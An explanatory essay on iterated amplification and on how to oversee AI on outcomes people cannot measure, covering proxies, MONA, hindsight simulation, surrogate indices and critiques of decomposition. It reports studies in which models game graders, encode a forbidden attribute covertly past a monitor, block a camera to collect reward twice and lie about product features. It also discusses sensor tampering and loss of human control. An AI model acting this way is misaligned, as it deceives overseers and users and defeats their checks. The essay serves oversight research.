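# Using iterated amplification to judge outcomes no unaided human can measure

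## What iterated amplification is and which outcomes it was meant to judge

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI model on judgements that no person could make alone. A person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives these to several copies of the current model and works out an answer from the replies. The model then trains on that answer, which should make it a slightly better assistant in the next round. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). They wanted a way to supervise AI on work such as setting economic policy or designing a transit system, where nobody can look at the result and mark it right or wrong.

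All machine learning depends on a training signal, which is a label, score or reward that measures how well the model did. In the game of Go, a program can compute the signal because the rules determine who won. For photographs or driving, a person has to label the picture or rate the ride. Christiano and colleagues called another class of tasks "beyond human" and included long-term prediction and transit design in it. They saw no general method for such tasks. An *overseer* is the person or system whose judgement supplies the training signal. A passenger can oversee a driving model, but in 2018 nobody was qualified to oversee an AI that designs transit systems.

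### Three ways an outcome can be hard to measure

Tasks land in the beyond-human class for quite different reasons, and a cure for one need not help with another.

Some results are too large for a person to take in. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a hundred-page design document and the question of what its largest risks are. Every fact the overseer needs is on some page, but the overseer lacks the time and memory to consider them all together. Instead, a person can look at small parts as needed and split the question until each piece depends on an isolated fact. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the method, uses the example of the security of a large computer network, where the smallest piece is whether one particular line in a log file looks suspicious.

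Other results arrive too late to use in training. As Christiano and colleagues point out, people could judge an economic policy fairly well by watching growth for several years, but a model that learns from a great many examples cannot wait that long for each one. A *long-run outcome* is a consequence that people will be able to observe, but only after training has to be over. Adding more readers does not make it observable any sooner, so the overseer has to predict it.

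The hardest outcomes to judge are those that no measurement captures, however long one waits. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), a LessWrong essay, gives the example of a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which works. Someone who wants to help Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he hopes for cannot use trial and error, because no later measurement shows whether the help was any good. The essay draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, between raising reported life satisfaction and helping someone live a good life, and between increasing wealth on paper and increasing real control over resources. An office can measure the first goal in each pair but not the second.

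A capable AI can also make a measurable outcome unmeasurable. In the comments under *What failure looks like* (2019), Carl Shulman quoted an earlier text by Christiano about a system that people reward for what they see on a screen. Such a system can earn its reward by improving the world or by controlling what reaches the sensors, and the second route is far less constrained. Christiano answered that people would probably manage this particular problem for quite a while, since most ways of corrupting a sensor involve steps that a weaker AI could recognise and penalise. He thought that this defence would eventually fail too. If he is right, a camera provides good evidence only while someone can still check what is happening around it.

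### Proxies and measurability bias

When developers can't measure the outcome they care about, they usually train on a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. Satisfaction and benefit may well increase together at first, but a model trained hard to raise the ratings may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high marks. They cite this as a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

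The proxy works at first and then stops working because the rating M is the sum of two parts, M = V + E, where V is the real benefit and E is everything else that affects the rating, such as flattery or a user's ignorance of what went wrong. Among ordinary products E varies little, so a higher M mostly means a higher V. A training process that searches far beyond ordinary products will raise M in whichever way is easiest. If flattery is easier than help, the later gains all come from E, and V can fall while M keeps rising. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the general pattern, in which a metric can improve a system until people rely on it so heavily that further optimisation does nothing or does harm.

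Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes the same thing happening to a whole society. Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and machine learning widens the gap between these and other goals because it can test an enormous number of strategies against a metric. Companies pursuing profit eventually manipulate customers and capture regulators, and police forces trying to reduce complaints and raise the reported sense of security eventually hide their own failures. For a while people notice and patch the proxies. Then the patching itself becomes too complicated for human reasoning and needs its own trial and error, which again aims at something easy to measure. This tendency is *measurability bias*, which means giving too much weight to effects that are easy to measure and too little to the rest. Christiano doubts there would be a single day when everyone agreed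 that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a time.

Shulman doubted that the slow decline in the middle of this story could last long. He argued that if people have AI that does roughly what they want, they will use it to build AI that does so better, and will undo problems such as social media feeds that manipulate users for clicks. If they have already lost the power to undo such problems, they will go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano's later comments on AXRP (2021), an AI safety interview podcast, serve as a reply to the hopeful case. He said that once people depend on a collective system much more powerful than they are, they have no other options, the system could stop them from reversing the changes, and over time they lose the ability to do so.

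Shulman can accept that and still say that people will act before it happens. But people can act early only if they can tell what the feed is doing to them. There is plenty of evidence when the goal is clicks, but when no instrument records the goal, someone would first need an overseer that can see the damage. The hopeful case depends on whether anyone can build one.

### The person, the model and the two together

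Amplification is a proposal for building such an overseer. Christiano and colleagues write H for a human expert, X for the model in training, and Amplify^H(X) for the composite of H and several copies of X working on one problem. To answer a question Q, H asks a fixed number of helpful subquestions one at a time, a copy of X answers each, and H then answers Q. *Amplification* is the step from X alone to this stronger composite, which is called the *amplified overseer*. *Iterated Amplification*, a chapter in an online AI safety textbook, defines amplification more broadly as any enhancement of an overseer's abilities, whether the overseer is a person or an AI. *Distillation* trains one fast model to reproduce the slow composite's answers.

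In each training cycle, H answers some questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion and final answer. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H's part, so H doesn't have to work through every example. H′ and the copies of X then answer many more questions together, and X trains on the resulting question-answer pairs. When X improves a little, so does the composite, and X can then learn more from it.

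At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone. X begins by learning the simple answers that H can give without help. H can then combine simple answers into slightly harder ones, X learns those, and the range of questions X can answer grows. Christiano and colleagues note that the copies of X need not work together efficiently, since X can still learn from the difference if ten copies do only ten per cent better than one. They also think copies of a model are easier to coordinate than a team of people, because the copies can work one after another and have no office politics. The method assumes that a person can see how to divide a task and can do the very small pieces. The 2018 experiments did not test this assumption, because they used a hand-written program in place of H on five toy problems.

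AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, uses a similar loop. It searches ahead from a position to find better moves than its neural network would pick without searching, then trains the network to match the search. The rules of the game determine who wins, so bad habits eventually lose games. Iterated amplification has no such outside objective. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H combines the subanswers, which usually involves value judgements as well as facts. Christiano and colleagues regard this as a strength, because they want the model to learn the goal along with the skill. But if H and X share an error, there is no final score to expose it.

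If every step worked perfectly, X would answer after one round as H would alone, after two as H would with copies of H to consult, and after three as H would if those copies had copies of their own. Researchers call the unlimited version HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH". If each person asks four subquestions and there are ten levels below the top, the resulting tree of people contains about 1.4 million copies of H. This tree is the standard that X is supposed to approach, but the trained model doesn't contain it. The hierarchy only produces training examples, and X may find a quite different and faster way to the same answers.

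Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, said in an AXRP (2021) interview that for everything the model knows, one should be able either to extract it or to create an overseer that knows it too and can therefore supervise the model adequately. This standard is hard for a tree of people to meet. A million copies of H can check one another's work, follow up side issues and read whole archives, but each copy still starts from what H knows and sees only the material that somebody supplies. Knowledge that a model picks up elsewhere and that nobody can check, which researchers call inaccessible information, may never enter the tree.

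### Two transit designs

Christiano and colleagues work through one example at length, the choice between two designs for a public transit system. Suppose the first is an underground line through the city centre and the second is a dense network of bus lanes. An AI will help the city choose, and someone has to decide what to train the AI on.

The developers could train the AI to imitate the verdicts of human planners, but those verdicts may be far from the best possible. They could instead train it to predict how transit systems fare in the long run, but each new data point takes ten years to collect. With amplification, a planner asks copies of the AI which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each, and lets them split these questions further. The planner weighs their answers and reaches a conclusion, and the AI trains on that conclusion without waiting ten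 years to see how a design turns out.

This one choice involves all three kinds of difficulty. The engineering reports, budgets and travel surveys already exist but are too long for one planner to read. Passenger numbers, breakdowns and repair bills in the tenth year will be easy to record, but only once that year arrives. The city presumably wants to know whether its people will be better off with the line than they would have been with the buses. Nobody will ever be able to measure that directly, because the city will build only one of the two. The answer also depends on how neighbourhoods change around the stations and on how much people today should give up for the future.

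An overseer biased toward what it can measure would replace the last question with one of the others without saying so. It would compare forecasts of passengers per day, or plan for a high score in a residents' survey in the opening year, and an AI trained on its verdicts would learn to design for those figures. But Christiano and colleagues included the social consequences of each design in their breakdown of the problem, along with the question of how to trade immediate costs against distant ones, and they wanted X to absorb the planner's values while answering such questions.

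More readers will help with the reports. The copies may also help with the tenth-year figures by thinking of more considerations, though they are still guessing. It is much less clear how much they help judge whether people will be better off, since each copy may fall back on the same convenient numbers that a lone planner would have used. It is therefore an open question whether an overseer made up of these copies can judge outcomes that nobody will ever observe, or can only read the reports faster.

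## Waiting for the result or predicting it

Developers can reward a model's decision after seeing how it turns out, or immediately, based on what an overseer expects to result. Christiano thinks only the second option is workable for long-run outcomes. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training strengthens those that earn rewards, would not work if each reward took 40 years to arrive. The overseer must therefore predict a decision's long-term consequences and judge how good they would be.

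Christiano points out that developers can carry out an action, watch its short-term effects and report them to the overseer before asking for a verdict, so the overseer need not predict from the plan alone. In the transit case, a city might run trial bus lanes for a month and give the planner the passenger counts. If the count were the reward, a week of free fares would raise it and the AI would learn to propose free fares. A planner who instead treats the count as evidence can give that week less weight. Christiano similarly sees simple proxies as hints that may help a learner get started and that developers should phase out as training goes on.

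### Comparing two actions

Christiano also prefers asking the overseer which of two actions is better to asking for a separate score for each. His example is measuring what one cup of coffee does for Alice's life by estimating her happiness a year later with and without the coffee, then subtracting. Suppose the coffee raises her happiness by a tenth of a point on a 100-point scale and each estimate is off by about ten points. If the two errors are independent, the difference is off by about fourteen points, which is 140 times the effect. An overseer who compares the two cases directly can ignore Alice's job, her health and everything else the coffee doesn't affect.

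C(a, a′) measures how much better action a is than action a′, so C(a′, a) = −C(a, a′). Two agents can each propose an action, with C(a, a′) as the reward for proposing a and C(a′, a) as the reward for proposing a′. At equilibrium, neither agent does anything plainly worse than another option it could have thought of. Christiano expects this modest guarantee to hold even when the overseer's preferences are somewhat inconsistent. But developers can usually carry out only one of the two actions. They can show the planner a month of real bus lanes, while the planner has to imagine the tunnel. Two transit designs also differ in far more ways than a morning with coffee differs from one without, so fewer of the errors cancel.

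### The prediction limit

Christiano points out that rewarding a learner based on a forecast limits its competence to that of the forecaster. If developers start with a human overseer, training will produce only human-level reasoning about distant consequences.

One can make this exact. Let V be the true long-run value of an action, and let I be the information that the overseer can take into account when scoring it. Of all the estimates that use only I, the average of V given I has the smallest expected squared error, and that error is

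E[(V − E[V | I])²] = E[Var(V | I)].

The right-hand side, the overseer's *prediction limit*, is the average variance that remains in V for someone who knows I. A learner with information J can reach E[Var(V | J)], which is no larger than the overseer's limit if J includes everything in I.

Suppose the value of plausible transit designs has a variance of 100, so that always guessing the average gives an expected squared error of 100. Suppose also that the planner's information reduces this error to 70 and the AI's information reduces it to 50. An amplified overseer that draws out everything the AI knows can then bring the error down from 70 to 50, but no lower. The remaining 50 comes from things neither of them has any information about, such as a recession in year six or an employer moving away, so further subquestions can't reduce it. The typical error, which is the square root of the expected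 squared error, falls from about 8.4 to 7.1, compared with 10 for always guessing the average. If the values and estimates follow a bell curve, the planner alone picks the better of two random designs about 68% of the time, and the amplified overseer does so 75% of the time.

The limit of 50 assumes that the planner knows nothing the AI doesn't. If the planner has walked the streets in question, the two together might get below it. Only facts the overseer can use should count as part of I, since a fact on page 90 of an engineering report doesn't help the planner if nobody connects it to the decision. Amplification can help a great deal because copies that read page 90 add its contents to I without anyone collecting new data.

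These figures are averages over designs that nobody chose in order to fool the planner. A learner searches for designs that score well, and if it knows more than the planner, it can find ones that look good given I but bad given J. The planner's error on those designs can be much larger than 70. Christiano's standard for an adequate reward rules this out. The reward must capture people's preferences "for all that the agent can tell", so that if two outcomes have the same expected reward, the agent can't predict which one people would prefer. J must therefore add nothing to I in predicting V, which means closing the gap of 20 entirely. Whether developers can get a model to report what it knows is a separate problem.

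Christiano argues that if a model trained on historical data could predict good consequences and the overseer couldn't, even a well-behaved agent working for the overseer's approval would have no incentive to use that understanding. A competitor who rewarded results would get a more useful system. But rewarding results is also dangerous, because someone who rewards a security system whenever no attack seems to have happened may end up with one that hides attacks.

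### Training on approval and ignoring results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, tests what happens when later results never reach the learner. The name abbreviates "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", meaning short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action based on its immediate reward plus all the rewards that follow from it. MONA replaces those later rewards with an approval score, which is the overseer's estimate, made without observing what the action led to, of how much the action improves future prospects. The learner can still act with the distant future in mind, but only in ways the overseer already expects to work.

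The team compared MONA with ordinary training in three small settings designed to elicit *reward hacking*, earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want. Both methods used the same rewards. In one setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A grader checked whether the tests were correct but not how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and poor code that passed them. Under MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

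In another setting the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training the model scored higher than is possible without using nationality, although the monitor found almost no mention of it. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. When the researchers changed only an applicant's nationality, from Welsh to English, the summary made the same finances sound worse. The model trained with MONA did not base its decisions on nationality, and it scored about as high as is possible without it.

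The remaining setting comes closest to measurement tampering. On a small grid, an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game once it detects a box going in. An agent trained over a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed in one box. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in their formal model, a MONA agent has an incentive at each step to control its current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards, because these don't enter its objective. It can still gain by fooling the overseer within a single step, so sycophantic answers remain a problem.

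The settings are tiny. The language model experiments had only two steps, and anything longer took place in a toy grid. The overseer was also mostly given good foresight by design. In the grid, the researchers computed the approval from a policy they already knew was the one they wanted, then added noise to it. With more noise, the agent had to optimise further ahead to complete the task at all, but even with a lot of noise they could find a horizon that gave good performance and no hacking. This is encouraging about random error in the overseer, but it is much weaker evidence about an overseer that is consistently wrong in the same direction.

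### Showing the evaluator a simulated result

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took nearly the opposite approach in *RLHS*. They worried that when evaluators have to forecast right after talking to the AI, the conversation can distort the forecast. A shopping assistant that calls a television perfect will get a good rating if the customer has not yet plugged the television in. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) criticizes the usual practice of collecting ratings at the moment of interaction for the same reason. Liang and colleagues use what they call hindsight simulation, in which a separate model simulates what the user does next and how it turns out before they ask for the rating.

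Their main experiment simulated a shop. The assistant could see three products with eight features each, but the customer had to ask about the features. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the result of each purchase and gave the ratings. The researchers measured true utility as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that lacked the required feature. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

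Training a Llama-2-7B assistant on immediate ratings brought satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. The assistant had learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. Training on ratings given after a simulated purchase lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised utility to +0.18. Utility still reached +0.12 when the small assistant model ran the simulation itself, less accurately. Liang and colleagues say this worked because the simulation is independent of the assistant's sales talk, so the assistant has nothing to gain by distorting it.

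A study with 200 people also compared two versions of a Llama-3-8B assistant, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on hindsight. Participants were about equally satisfied at first, giving average ratings of 3.74 out of 5 for the first assistant and 3.69 for the second. After they learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the averages were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate was 64 per cent for the first assistant and 23 per cent for the second.

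The future is easy to simulate in the shop example because a table already records whether the television has 8K resolution. When an outcome is really uncertain, the prediction limit applies to simulations too. A simulator gives the evaluator some of the information in J, but it cannot add information that nobody has. In the transit example, estimating V from a single simulated future drawn from the AI's own uncertainty would give an expected squared error of 100, with 50 from the world and 50 from the simulation. Averaging ten simulated futures reduces it to 55. Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error from simulating only a limited stretch of the future, but the bound is loose when the future counts for a lot. If each year counts 5 per cent less than the one before, the bound for ten simulated years still allows an error of more than half the full range of possible values.

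Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight feedback for a different reason. In the loan setting, they tried basing the approval score on how well a frozen copy of the model did when it finished the task. Reward hacking returned because the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen copy responded to the hint. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its outcome, even a simulated one.

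The two results are consistent, given what each team counted as a good outcome. In the shop, the measure was right because customers wanted a feature and either got it or didn't. In the loan task, the score rewarded something the designers had forbidden, and the frozen copy passed on that fault. So hindsight is most useful where people already have a sound way to measure the result. A simulation of the city in year ten will be very informative about passenger numbers, but it would need a way to represent whether residents are better off. If it used a simulated survey, the simulator would reintroduce the measurability bias.

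### Predicting from early measurements

Economists have a more mechanical way to turn early evidence into a forecast. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measures into one prediction of a long-term outcome. Each early measure is a *surrogate*, meaning that it stands in for the later outcome, as tumour size does for survival. The method needs two groups of people. For the first group, which took part in an experiment, researchers know who received a treatment and what the early measures were. For the second, they know the early measures and the long-term outcome, so they can learn to predict the outcome from the measures. The surrogate index is that prediction, and the estimated long-term effect is the difference in the average index between treated and untreated people in the experiment.

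In the simplest case, if smaller classes raise mathematics and reading scores, one multiplies each gain by how strongly that score predicts graduation in the second data set and adds the products. The answer is correct under three assumptions. Treatment must be as good as random among people with the same background. The early measures and the long-term outcome must be related in the same way in both data sets. And the whole effect of the treatment must pass through the early measures, so that once these and a person's background are known, knowing whether the person was treated doesn't help predict the outcome. Economists call this surrogacy. Smaller classes would violate it if they also taught patience, which raises earnings but doesn't show up in test scores.

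Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job training programme from the 1980s with nine years of records. They hid the long-term results for the Riverside site and predicted them from six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data, using what they had learned from 13,725 people at three other sites. Using the index, they predicted that average employment over the nine years would rise by 6.1 percentage points, close to the 6.4 found in the experiment. Assuming that the effect of the first six quarters would last gave 11.7, nearly twice the experimental result, because the programme's benefit faded. This supports Christiano's advice to treat early effects as evidence. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports a similar contrast in a business setting, where choosing a policy directly on one to six months of revenue did not detectably beat the status quo. After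 the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue.

The check also shows how much the estimate depends on the assumptions. Once the early data covered six quarters, knowing who had been in the programme added almost nothing to the prediction, as surrogacy requires. However, the relation between early and late employment differed somewhat between Riverside and the other sites. Without the assumption of surrogacy, the data would have allowed any effect from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Athey and colleagues could test the assumptions only because they had the nine-year outcomes. Anyone using the method in practice would have just the two partial data sets, which can't be used to test the assumptions.

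Online platforms use the same kind of forecast all the time, since they run thousands of experiments a year and can't leave each one going for months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed, after a day of discussion, that long-run effects seldom have the opposite sign to short-run ones. It cites a Netflix analysis of 200 experiments in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95 per cent of the time. It also reports that reversals are more common with changes to content quality, some pricing experiments, and games that charge players so heavily that revenue rises at first and then falls as players leave. In one test of content quality, Facebook switched off some of its filters for a random group of users, whose activity was higher than normal after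 a month but lower after two years.

Two months is short for a long-run outcome, and most of those experiments were not attempts to beat the forecast. Sigerson and colleagues describe what happens when people do try. A team might find that engagement after seven days correlates with engagement after 60 days, and then send users a notification every seven days. The notifications raise the early number but break its link to the later one. Athey and colleagues give the similar example of clickbait, where clicks used to predict purchases because past advertisements were informative. A learner trained on a surrogate index would constantly make such attempts, with far more ideas than a product team. An overseer could notice that the notifications were suspicious and mark them down, provided it looked at how the number went up.

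### What a forecast never learns

If the reward is based on a forecast and the camera footage from year ten never enters it, an AI gains nothing by tampering with the camera, even if nobody would have noticed. Farquhar and colleagues stress this point because the usual remedy, spotting a hack and patching the reward, works only on hacks that someone can spot.

Surprises never correct a learner trained on predicted results. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would have had great difficulty finding it, because human judges would have scored it badly at the time and the win would not have counted. Go's rules determine the winner exactly, so ignoring the result has no benefit there. In a city, a plan that baffles every planner may be brilliant or may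 exploit a flaw in the measurements, and it is often impossible to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer follow. In 2025 they did not recommend it for the systems of the day, whose hacks people could still mostly catch.

Training on predictions also leaves the overseer's consistent errors uncorrected. Suppose the overseer is a planner who always underestimates the repair bills of underground lines. When the planner's scores differ from the best estimate they could have made, the squared difference adds to the prediction limit. If the limit is 70 and the scores are five points too high for tunnels and five too low for buses, the expected squared error is 95, hardly better than the 100 from blind guessing. Training on results would eventually expose the mistake, but an AI trained on the planner's forecasts learns to repeat it, however many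 examples it sees.

Developers could use results to correct the overseer instead of the learner, by checking old forecasts when the outcomes arrive. This is slow, and Sigerson and colleagues' experts found that lessons from one class of experiment carry over poorly to another. Christiano also noticed that it brings back some of the old danger. An overseer will sometimes approve an action because similar actions have worked out well before, and Christiano thinks this kind of reasoning is unavoidable. But if some past measures against hackers only seemed to work because they kept the alarm from detecting intrusions, an overseer that relies on past results will approve more of them. To avoid this, it would have to understand why the earlier measures seemed to work, which usually means breaking the question into smaller ones.

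## Splitting a question about the future into smaller ones

Breaking a question into subquestions, and those into smaller ones, produces a tree. Researchers call the splitting and recombining *decomposition*, and they call the questions at the bottom, which someone answers directly, *leaf questions*. Christiano and colleagues wrote out a tree for comparing two transit designs, in enough detail to show which parts of the answer still depend on foresight.

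### The transit tree

The tree has three main branches: comparing how useful the designs are, comparing what they cost, and searching each one for risks. Usefulness divides into the needs of particular groups of passengers, the capacity and likely use of each system, and general performance, such as delays and waiting times. Cost divides into non-financial costs, construction, maintenance, and the trade-off between paying now and paying later. The next level down has seventeen questions. Some call for existing facts, some for forecasts, and some for a decision about what matters. The table sorts a selection of them.

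| Question in the tree | Type | Where an answer could come from |
|---|---|---|
| How many people use transit now? | Lookup | Ticket records, corrected for passengers the gates miss |
| What did comparable projects cost to build? | Lookup | Accounts of finished tunnels and bus networks |
| What interest would the city pay on its debt? | Lookup, then forecast | Today's rates, then a guess about later loans |
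| How many people will use each design? | Forecast | Current use, extended along its trend |
| How often will the system be out of service? | Forecast | Records from other cities |
| How will this project's cost differ from earlier ones? | Forecast | Soil surveys, wages, the builders' track record |
| What social consequences will the system have? | Forecast and value judgement | Studies of other cities, then a view on which changes are good |
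| How much should distant costs count against immediate ones? | Value judgement | The residents, or whoever decides for them |

In the original tree, a single line covers both present and future use: evaluate current usage, correct for measurement issues, and extrapolate trends. Only the first step is a lookup. A copy of the AI that receives this line still has to judge whether the trend will last, which it can't look up in any record.

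Splitting turns one forecast about a whole city into many lookups and a smaller number of assumptions about how closely the future will resemble the past, for example that this tunnel will exceed its budget about as badly as the last ten did. This helps if the last ten tunnels resemble the new one. The lookups lower the prediction limit, but the assumptions are still forecasts, and things nobody knows can make them wrong.

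Of the seventeen lines, only the one about "intrinsic time preferences" is purely a matter of values. The other value judgements come in when someone combines the answers and has to weigh a shorter journey against a lost park, or decide which risks the city should accept. A planner with perfect answers to every lookup and forecast would still have to make these judgements, though Christiano and colleagues expected X to help with them eventually.

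### How much has to be true

Amplification assumes that splitting a question helps, and this assumption has a weak form and a strong one. The weak form requires only that a final copy of X that reads the subanswers does somewhat better than one that never saw them. Christiano and colleagues grant that solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole. But they support the assumption by citing human organisations, which often do far better than any individual.

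But an inefficient split is fine only as long as the next one also helps, because training needs a new gain in every round and gains can run out. If each round made the model ten per cent better on some measure, ten rounds would make it 2.6 times as good. If the first gain were ten per cent and each later gain half the one before, the total improvement would never exceed about 21 per cent.

The strong claim is that small, separate steps can reach any judgement. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano gave a more careful version, which they call the factored cognition hypothesis. They found it plausible that a substantial proportion of what a model knows has a supporting argument in which a person could understand every step, even if the argument is very long. This is roughly the claim that a large enough HCH tree could work out the answer. The argument need not match how the model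 reached its answer, which may have been through shortcuts it learned from data.

They also give a reason for doubt. Experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of something even when they can't write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An engineer who has worked on forty stations may know that a proposed layout will jam at rush hour long before she can say why. If she can answer only through small steps that the planner can follow, some of what she knows may never reach the planner.

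The choice of split would matter less if there were an outside measure of quality. As Christiano and colleagues point out, developers could then let an AI search for whatever predictor worked best, and nobody would need to propose a split. Without such a measure, the split defines the task, so a bad split wastes effort and also means the model learns to answer a different question. Even the weak form becomes hard to check, because there is no score to show whether the subanswers helped.

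### When the tree misrepresents the question

A *faithful decomposition* splits a question into parts that together cover everything the answer depends on, and the final answer is actually based on those parts. A decomposition can fail to be faithful in three ways.

The tree may be missing a consideration. In the transit tree, the branch on risks is a single instruction to search for possible problems, with no smaller questions below it. Suppose no copy considers that rising rents near the new stations could push out the people who most need the line. Better answers to the existing questions won't fix that omission. The planner should ask another copy what the tree has left out, but that copy learned from much the same material as the others and may miss the same things.

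Context may also get lost between parts. Say one copy forecasts 200,000 passengers a day, assuming the present fare of 2 euros, while another calculates that the city needs a fare of 4 euros to repay its loan. A planner who multiplies the two answers expects 800,000 euros a day. If the higher fare cuts the number of passengers to 120,000, the city collects only 480,000. Both copies answered their own questions well, but neither answer mentioned that the passenger forecast assumed a 2-euro fare. The planner could have included the new fare in the passenger question, but would have had to know in advance that the two questions depended on each other.

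Finally, the verdict may not depend on the subanswers. A planner who preferred the tunnel from the start can write a verdict that cites every subanswer but is based on none of them, and a model can do the same. One can test for this by changing a subanswer, such as doubling the repair bill, and seeing whether the verdict changes. The weak form of the assumption doesn't prevent this problem, because the final copy of X is free to use or ignore what it reads. That is harmless to a developer who only wants better answers, but it defeats the purpose of oversight, because the planner can't judge a verdict by checking subanswers that it wasn't based on.

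### Helpers who never see the whole

In 2018, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked Christiano to consider helpers who each work for a single day, start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes. Yudkowsky could think of no simple metaphor that would let someone without calculus use the idea in a design. The helpers might carry out the steps of a larger program, as a clerk can follow rules for rearranging symbols in a language she can't read. But then the understanding would be in the program, and the helpers' good intentions would have no effect on what it did, because none of them would know what it was doing.

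Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He expected that people, even if each had only a short time, would eventually converge on good enough answers to the questions we face. He thought harmful behaviour comes from specific optimisation pressures, such as a search for whatever wins approval, and denied that his case rested on good parts making a good whole. He wanted to start with weak helpers that do no such searching, combine them in a way that doesn't introduce any, and repeat. He conceded that helpers with good aims could still carry out a harmful search together, in which case amplification would have failed. He thought the remaining disagreement was about how far mental work can be split, and hoped to settle it by experiment.

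Yudkowsky's case is a limited problem for the transit comparison, where most of the tree uses ideas that a planner already has. It is more serious for the social consequences, because someone might need months to form the concept that would explain how a district changes after a station opens.

One reply is that the copies can work in sequence, each continuing where the last stopped. A toy problem from the 2018 experiments shows when this works. The model receives a rule that sends each of 64 items to another position in the list, and has to say where an item ends up after up to 63 moves. To find where it lands after 32, H asks where it is after 16 and then where that position leads after 16 more. The split works because the second copy needs only the name of one item from the first. A copy with a half-formed view of a city's future has nothing so compact to pass on.

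Developers could also let each helper run for longer. As Yudkowsky understood the proposal, it limited helpers to one day because nobody could collect enough examples if each took a person a month. A model that works for longer needs fewer handovers and loses less context, which makes good answers easier to reach. But this gives up some of the small, checkable steps that splitting was meant to provide. The planner has larger pieces to check, and if a single helper does the whole job, the planner has only the verdict.

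### The comparison with offices

In 2022 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised an objection, though he warned that he was giving his intuitions rather than his considered view. He thinks of HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and sees no reason why it should escape what makes real ones incompetent. Most people in real bureaucracies mean well, but they lack good interfaces, meaning ways to divide a job so that each part can go ahead without constant discussion with the others. For example, a business owner who knows what she wants and a lawyer who knows contract law will usually write a worse contract together than an owner who also knows the law. An engineer who joined the discussion had worked on projects where the best way to fix a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm. Two helpers, one assigned the laser and the other the algorithm, would be unlikely to find that solution.

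Defenders of amplification answered that much of what goes wrong in firms comes from people wanting different things, while copies of one model don't compete for promotion. Wentworth replied that information problems cause at least as much of the trouble. He had worked in start-ups of about twenty people who shared a goal and still had coordination problems. He was more receptive to the argument that copies can learn an elaborate way of working together through shared training, whereas a firm has to teach it to every employee. If the case for HCH depends on this, he said, it should be central to the proposals and researchers should be testing it on people.

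He also described how false messages could spread through a tree of well-meaning workers. A worker far down the tree ignores the assigned question and reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is gripping enough, the next worker passes it up. In a tree of 1.4 million copies, if one in 10,000 lapsed this way, there would be about 140 such messages. The messages that were hardest to ignore would reach the top, whether or not they were true.

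Organisations that outperform their members are good evidence for the weak form of the assumption, while Wentworth's examples are mainly evidence against the strong form. An assembly line shows that people can split some jobs very well, but a tree of subquestions for a long-run question needs a good split at every level. One subquestion that can't be split well can make the final judgment unreliable if the rest of the tree depends on it.

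### Safe parts and a safe whole

A similar dispute arose in 2025 over a proposal that many simulated researchers, each working for three months, could together produce what one would produce in six. A critic answered that some computations can't go much faster without exponentially many workers, because each step needs the result of the one before. Having the researchers work in turn helps only to the extent that each can tell the next everything that matters. Making each worker's job as trivial as imitating a single logic gate avoids both limits. But then the safety of the workers is no evidence that the whole is safe, since a computer made of harmless gates can run a harmful program.

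The defender agreed that the scheme was probably far from the best available. He had meant it to illustrate how a series of handovers could stay safe if no model in the series was badly misaligned, and did not expect it to scale efficiently. The objection therefore still applies to very small pieces. A copy that compares bus fares in twelve cities understands its task, and a planner can see what the answer is for. Few people could say the same of a copy that adds up column 40 of a table without being told the table's purpose. Smaller pieces are easier to check, but the honesty of the copies working on them does less to protect the final verdict.

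### Errors that nobody can find

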